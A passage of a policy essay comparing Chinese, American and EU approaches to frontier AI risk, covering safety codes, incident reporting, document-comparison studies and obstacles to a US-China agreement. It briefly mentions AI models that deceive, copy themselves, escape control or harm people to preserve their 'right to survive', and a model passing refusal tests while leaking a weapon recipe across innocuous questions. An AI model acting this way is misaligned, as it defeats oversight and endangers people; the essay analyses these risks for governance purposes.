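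*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the Code works. A company defines tiers of risk by what a model can do and plans safeguards for each. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company estimates when it might reach them. The company also reports serious incidents on a fixed timetable, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. The Code is voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding, so a company that doesn't follow the Code must prove in another way that it complies with the Act.

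California and New York have passed similar laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Neither the EU nor the two states set a general limit on how fast AI may improve, and a company with suitable safeguards can keep developing stronger models.

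### China on six questions

| Question | Chinese state | Ban campaign | Controlled pace | Trump administration | Critics of present harms | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence expected? | No forecast, but TC260 sees self-improvement already | Yes, unless people stop it | Very powerful AI, perhaps soon | Uses the word for existing AI | They reject the prediction as speculation | Plans for stronger models, without a forecast |
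| Is extinction named? | Threats to "human survival", rarely | Yes, as the main danger | Yes, as one danger | Not in Trump's statements | No | No; "loss of control" |
| Does consciousness matter? | "Self-awareness" in the 2024 and 2025 warnings, less since | No | Not for the danger | No | Not part of the argument | Not one of the four risks |
| What comes first? | Development, together with security | Survival | Time for safety, with democracies ahead | Staying in the lead | Justice for people AI harms now | Safeguards before a model goes on sale |
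| Who should act? | The state; the UN abroad | Governments, by agreement | Companies, then democracies, then all states | American companies and the president | Affected communities | Regulators and developers |
| What is the remedy? | Standards, testing, human control, emergency response | Prohibition | Outside evaluators, speed limits, chip controls | Company reviews, few rules, chip controls | Regulation and refusal of harmful systems | Risk tiers, safety plans, incident reports |

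The table shows that a government's use of the word "superintelligence" is a poor guide to what it expects from AI. Trump uses the word constantly, but mostly as a new name for ordinary AI. Chinese plans and standards hardly use it, yet TC260 wrote in September 2026 that AI was already accelerating its own progress and might develop beyond human control. Counting the word in official documents would therefore greatly overstate Washington's concern about superintelligence relative to Beijing's.

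The Chinese state's position on extinction risk falls between those of the ban campaign and the White House. Framework 3.0 and the November essay in *Qiushi* mention threats to human survival, but Xi has not mentioned them. In the United States, individual lawmakers have been more direct than either president. In 2024, Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too much to ignore.

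Chinese writers have linked AI's dangers to consciousness more than most Western writers have. Rendall and colleagues call it a misconception that AI must be conscious to threaten people, because training can produce strategic behaviour with or without experience. The model risks in version 3.0 of TC260's Framework do not depend on awareness either, so the two debates have moved closer on this point.

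China's priorities are closer to Trump's than to Amodei's, since both governments put development ahead of limits. But Trump talks about leading the world in the technology and treats regulation as a threat to that lead, whereas China's planners want AI in most factories, clinics and offices, and expect regulation to help people trust it. A Chinese company that was six months behind could still contribute fully to AI Plus, while an American one would count as a failure under Trump's policy.

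China's remedies look most like Europe's. Both rely on risk grades, testing and incident response, and give regulators a large role. But they differ in the harms they aim to prevent. The Chinese rules also protect the party's control of information, and AI Plus calls for more AI in policing, which Western critics of AI's present harms would count among those harms.

### Two common errors

Chinese official bodies do address extreme risks, contrary to the common argument that China ignores them and that any American restraint would therefore hand it the future. TC260's warnings are the clearest evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In 2024 TC260 had also told providers of generative AI to be careful with models that could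 deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, so it was considering deception before Yao and his colleagues raised it in 2025.

However, the emergency list doesn't show what officials expect to happen. An "AI security incident" could be a leak of personal data or a wave of deepfakes, and China's existing rules mostly cover harms of that kind. The evidence shows that parts of the Chinese state plan for severe AI accidents, but it doesn't show that the leadership considers extinction likely.

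The Chinese government does not share the Western wish for a halt. Under the state's plans, officials are to explore paths to general AI and spread the technology quickly, and no national plan or version of the Framework discussed here calls for a general pause. Campaigners can quote Xi on human control and Yao on elimination, but these statements don't show that Beijing is waiting for an American offer to halt. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the call for a ban as individuals, and Chinese officials describe control as a way to let development continue safely.

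Western governments don't want to stop AI development, so the phrase "the Western wish to stop" is also misleading. Trump rejected brakes on AI in September, and the EU lets companies proceed if they have safeguards. A Chinese official who opposes a pause agrees with the White House on this point.

### What comparisons of documents have found

Three studies compare Chinese and American texts more systematically. The broadest is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024 from governments, companies and a few other bodies. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then independently rated the overlap between the countries' views on each subject as strong, moderate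 or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Use of AI to improve safety; consultation with companies and experts |
| Moderate | Fragile performance, bias, unexplained decisions, dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity | Audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
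| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on the least controversial subjects, such as the need for reliable AI. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much more discussion of these dangers in the American documents. A 2024 Chinese standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but TC260 removed the passage in a later draft.

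Much of this comparison is now out of date. Nine documents from the US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and Trump revoked the most important of these documents, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in 2025. China's TC260 published its first warning about runaway AI five months after the researchers had collected their documents, in a text that also covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Repeating the study now would probably turn up more about loss of control in Chinese government documents and less in US federal ones. California and New York have since passed laws that address loss of control, but the study's rules excluded state and provincial texts.

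Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared the views of individuals rather than policies. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "general AI", "existential risk" and "alignment", used a similar procedure in English, and prioritized officials, senior academics and experts who advise governments. They found that experts in both countries worried about intelligence explosions and AI escaping human control. For example, Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, wrote in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive".

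They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and, as they explain, left out the debate over whether those risks are real, so their method could hardly have produced a different answer. The result shows that serious people in both countries have these fears, but it can't show how common the fears are or whether they influence policy.

Wasil and Durgin also noted in 2024 that the United States had an AI safety institute and China had announced no plans for one. In February 2025, Chinese experts founded CnAISDA as a partial counterpart. Rendall and colleagues report that US cuts early that year led to the dismissal of most federal employees who worked on AI, including AI safety. Both changes narrowed the institutional gap between the two countries.

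The oldest of the three studies, *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022), compared 16 American documents with national and local Chinese ones. It used tf-idf, which gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document but rare in the rest of the collection. The Chinese texts concentrated on industry, technology and innovation, and differed less from one another than the American texts did. Priorities in the American texts changed from one president to the next, and words such as "American" and "leadership" became more frequent under Trump.

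Hine and Floridi also found that American documents treated China as a competitor, while Chinese documents barely mentioned America. The full report of a US commission on AI and national security mentions China 205 times. Only one national Chinese document, a paper on technical standards, mentions America, and it does so eight times. These counts exaggerate the contrast because the American report is much longer. Per word, it mentions China about three times as often as the Chinese paper mentions America. A rival country is also more relevant to a report on national security than to a paper on technical standards.

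Chinese officials can also complain about the United States without naming it, as they did in the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. By September 2026 some officials were writing more openly, and the minister of state security named American models as a danger to China. But that was in an essay on security, so the original finding may still hold for development plans.

Hine and Floridi's finding that American policy is unstable has held up better than their description of China as silent. Trump's cancellation of Biden's order was a larger change than any they measured. It gives China a practical reason to doubt an American promise on AI, because the next president could withdraw it.

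### Do the experts agree?

Brian Tse of Concordia AI thinks Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame the risks and which they put first, CNA reports. Tse knows both groups well, since Concordia has offices in Beijing and Singapore and helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for catastrophic risks in 2025. He also works on cooperation between them, so he has some reason to emphasize what they share.

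The EU Code, the Californian law and the Chinese Framework all list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers. The Shanghai framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, much as Western companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Chinese and Western scientists have also signed joint statements on loss of control.

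But the scientists who sign joint statements are the ones most likely to agree. Western experts are divided, and DAIR's researchers would reject the list that Tse's colleagues and Anthropic share. Many Chinese researchers consider an intelligence explosion a remote prospect. Tse's claim is convincing about AI safety specialists but much less so about AI experts in general.

Differences in framing can also have large practical effects. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested models for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. The question in Biden's order was how much AI would add to an attacker's ability to make a weapon, beyond what the internet already offers.

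These approaches lead to different tests, even when both evaluators are worried about chemical weapons. An evaluator who treats a nerve agent as forbidden content asks the model for the recipe and checks that it refuses. An evaluator concerned with the attacker's ability gives a novice the model and measures how much further they get than someone with only a search engine. A model might refuse to give the recipe but answer twenty innocent-looking questions whose answers together provide it. That model would pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

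CAICT later classed such items as red lines, so the difference may be shrinking. The difference in priorities is harder to close because governments have limited staff and money. State security minister Chen Yixin began with deepfakes and influence operations, and an official who follows that order may never get to self-improving AI. Tse is probably right that the experts could write a common list of risks within a week, but their governments would find it much harder to agree on which risks justify spending money, assigning inspectors or delaying a product.

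### What the differences mean for an agreement

China and the United States both use the phrase "human control", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that a person must approve a missile strike, and the two governments have agreed to this kind of control for nuclear weapons and perhaps for other major military actions. It can mean that a company must be able to stop an AI agent that is deleting files, which China's agent guidelines deal with. It can also mean that developers must prove they could control a more powerful model before they build it. Only this last requirement would restrict the development of superintelligence, and neither government has offered it.

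Vague wording helped Xi and Trump agree in Washington and Shenzhen, but it will cause trouble when officials have to apply it. Hürriyet Daily News lists attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and out-of-control agents as shared concerns, and military use and mass surveillance as likely points of conflict. If an American chatbot spread a political rumour in China, Chinese officials might report it through the incident channel from the September summit as a security incident, while American officials might see only free speech. The channel would work better if the two sides first agreed on a short list of events that both consider dangerous.

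Suspicion is a harder problem, as each side believes that restraint would benefit the other. Trump said that only China was happy about the American campaign against AI and data centres, while *Global Times* called Amodei's proposed slowdown a plot to hold China back. Vance's "Trojan horse" remark is also close to the Chinese view that the companies want regulation for their own profit.

Recent events have given both sides more reason to distrust each other. In September Trump said the American lead was a year or more and that he meant to keep it, according to CBS News. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. The next day Washington tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry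 threatened countermeasures. Xi and Trump still promised more cooperation on AI that week, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Rendall and colleagues think that talk of a race could create one, because China may feel compelled to join even if it isn't racing now. They also point out that the US government has been inconsistent. It allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do. American policy is therefore a poor guide to American intentions, so Chinese planners may prepare for the worst.

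Even governments that trusted each other more would need a way to check compliance. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missiles and bombers. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Inspectors could look for large data centres and advanced chips, but better algorithms would probably let developers eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so counting chips would work only for a time.

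Inspectors inside the laboratories could see more. Amodei has proposed outside evaluators for American companies, and Trump's accord with the companies includes external reviews. China relies on outside testing, standards and security assessments, and has not proposed independent monitors inside its companies. Neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors access to its best unreleased models, which are commercial secrets and possible weapons.

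Published models are easier to check, because anyone can download and test a Chinese open model, and Chinese researchers can test an American one if they can get customer access. Testing could reveal a dangerous product, but not a secret model or a training run that breaks an agreed limit. A ban on superintelligence, or a limit on how fast it is developed, would depend on information about that hidden activity, which outsiders can't get.

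The most realistic agreements are therefore those that still help if one side cheats. If China reported an escaped agent and the United States hid one, China would lose little and might get help. Both sides could also build on existing rules, since TC260's emergency guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity, and the EU and the two American states set deadlines for reports. Officials could agree which Chinese level corresponds to an incident that a Californian company must report within 24 hours, and exchange alerts above that level.

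Another possibility is joint research on safety. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed where other plans fail, because it would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it. Some research would be hard to share, since a method that makes a model obey its developer also makes it more useful to an army. Work on shutdown mechanisms or detecting deception might be easier to share, although a government could still worry about revealing its own models' weaknesses.

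Siddiqui and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while remaining rivals. Similar cooperation would suit the present policies of the United States and China, because neither would have to stop building AI. For the same reason, it would not satisfy Yao or the other supporters of a ban, who think the AI being built is itself the danger.
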